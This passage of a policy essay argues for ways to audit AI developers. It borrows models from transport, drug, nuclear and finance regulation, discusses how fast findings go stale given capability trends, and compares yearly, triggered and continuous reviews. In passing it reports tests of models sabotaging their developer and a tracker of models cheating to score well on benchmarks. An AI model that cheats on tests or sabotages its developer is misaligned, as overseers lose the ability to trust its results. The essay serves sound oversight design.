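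In transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. But when it sends the Department of Transportation a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board then publicly rates the reply. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, can ground aircraft. The day after the Alaska Airlines blowout in January 2024, it grounded about 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s until each passed an inspection.

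Drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine. The agency also inspects factories, and if it sends a company a warning letter, it closes the case only after verifying that the company has made the corrections.

Each nuclear plant has at least two inspectors permanently on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. In finance, the board that inspects auditors keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for a year. If the firm doesn't fix the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time, the board publishes the criticisms.

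The approaches from transport and finance would be the easiest to copy. A duty to answer findings within 90 days needs no agreement on how safe a model must be, and under it many of the 154 cases that got no response would end in a repair, a refusal or a broken rule. Delayed publication would let a developer fix a dangerous weakness before attackers learn of it, and the deadline would give the developer a reason to hurry. AI changes much too fast for a delay of a year, but the same rule could work with a limit of one or two months.

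Drug approval is much harder to imitate because a drug trial compares patients' health under agreed rules, while AI testers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to sabotage its developer. Regulators' powers don't guarantee good decisions, as the FAA's record with Boeing shows. But a duty to reply and an independent check of repairs would be worthwhile even if governments never approve models before release.

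### How long a finding stays valid

Reassuring findings go out of date faster than findings of fault, which hold until someone fixes the problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when one of them changes. For example, a finding that a model can't help novices make a weapon might apply only to one version of the model with a particular filter switched on.

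New models make old findings obsolete even when nobody touches the settings. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over an interval of t months it therefore grows by a factor of

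2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The length of task a model can handle would grow about tenfold (2^3.33) between annual audits and about 1.8-fold (2^0.83) between quarterly ones. An auditor who tested a model that could handle tasks that take a day would return a year later to one that could handle tasks that take two working weeks.

Slow reporting makes this worse. If an annual audit takes three months, the newest published evidence will be 15 months old just before the next report appears. By then, time horizons would have grown 18-fold.

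These figures describe tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other tasks is less even. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A finding about a model's hacking skill may therefore go out of date sooner than one about its strategic judgement.

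In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving at real work. He points out that inside OpenAI, the length of tasks the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. In March, the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. So at these lower success rates, the length of task they could manage had more than doubled in seven months, while METR's trend would predict almost a fourfold increase. These rates are OpenAI's estimates, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Naam's objection weakens the case for urgency, but it doesn't justify auditing only once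 a year, because task length would more than triple between audits even if it doubled only every seven months.

### Yearly, triggered and continuous reviews

An auditor could return at fixed intervals, return when something important changes, or never leave. Each approach depends on different records.

| Timing | What it does well | What it can miss | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Tracks management and safety culture; checks repairs from the last visit | Faults that come and go between visits | Every model version used since the last visit, with dated logs of changes to safeguards |
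| Triggered by new models or incidents | Sends scarce assessors where the risk has changed | Events the developer doesn't notice or report | A dated notice of each trigger, and copies of logs and settings from before and after |
| Continuous | Catches short-lived faults and gradual changes | Faults that nobody has thought to look for | Live logs, alerts and settings, plus the assessor's own notes |

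Annual audits could have missed Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure, which could have begun just after one audit and ended just before the next. A quarterly audit that tested the contractors' connection would have found it within three months. An automatic monitor that sent a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every connection each day would have found it within a day.

A fixed schedule also lets a developer tidy up before the auditors arrive. Unannounced visits, which inspectors use in food and drug factories and for international nuclear safeguards, reduce this problem. An AI developer would then have to keep its records in order all year. It would also need to vet the assessors and prepare their computers in advance, because it could hardly do so on the day of a visit.

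Triggered reviews depend heavily on the developer, because most of the triggers that Charnock and colleagues suggest are visible only inside the company. These include a major increase in capability, new permissions for agents, changes to monitoring and a serious incident. A rule requiring a review after a "serious incident" might not have applied to the message board that OpenAI staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in, because the company didn't yet see it as serious. Specific triggers, such as any unauthorised internet access, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

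Continuous monitoring is already practical for some public models. In early December the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In tests of whether models cheat to score well, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tracker like this can test a new model soon after its release, but it can't examine internal logs or unreleased models.

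In some cases, Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping assessors inside the company continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They cite American slaughterhouses, where work can't proceed without a federal inspector, and the largest banks, where examiners stay on site. They also suggest that colleagues who work off site periodically review the assessors' findings, because long stays could make assessors too friendly with the staff.

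More data doesn't by itself make monitoring better. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors need access to people. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce doubts that sampling real conversations can reveal new kinds of problems before they happen. Periodic deep reviews are therefore still useful. Brundage and colleagues would combine them with automatic monitoring of systems that change quickly and extra reviews after releases and incidents.

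There are probably enough assessors to start. METR has six people at Anthropic, and teams of that size at all six companies that signed the White House accord would require 36 people. Separate teams for sabotage, cyberattacks and biological weapons would require 108, a large part of the few hundred specialists available worldwide. Until more people train for the work, it makes most sense to keep assessors at the companies continuously for monitoring and sabotage, where a change in settings can invalidate a good result overnight. Specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons could come whenever a developer trains a substantially stronger model.
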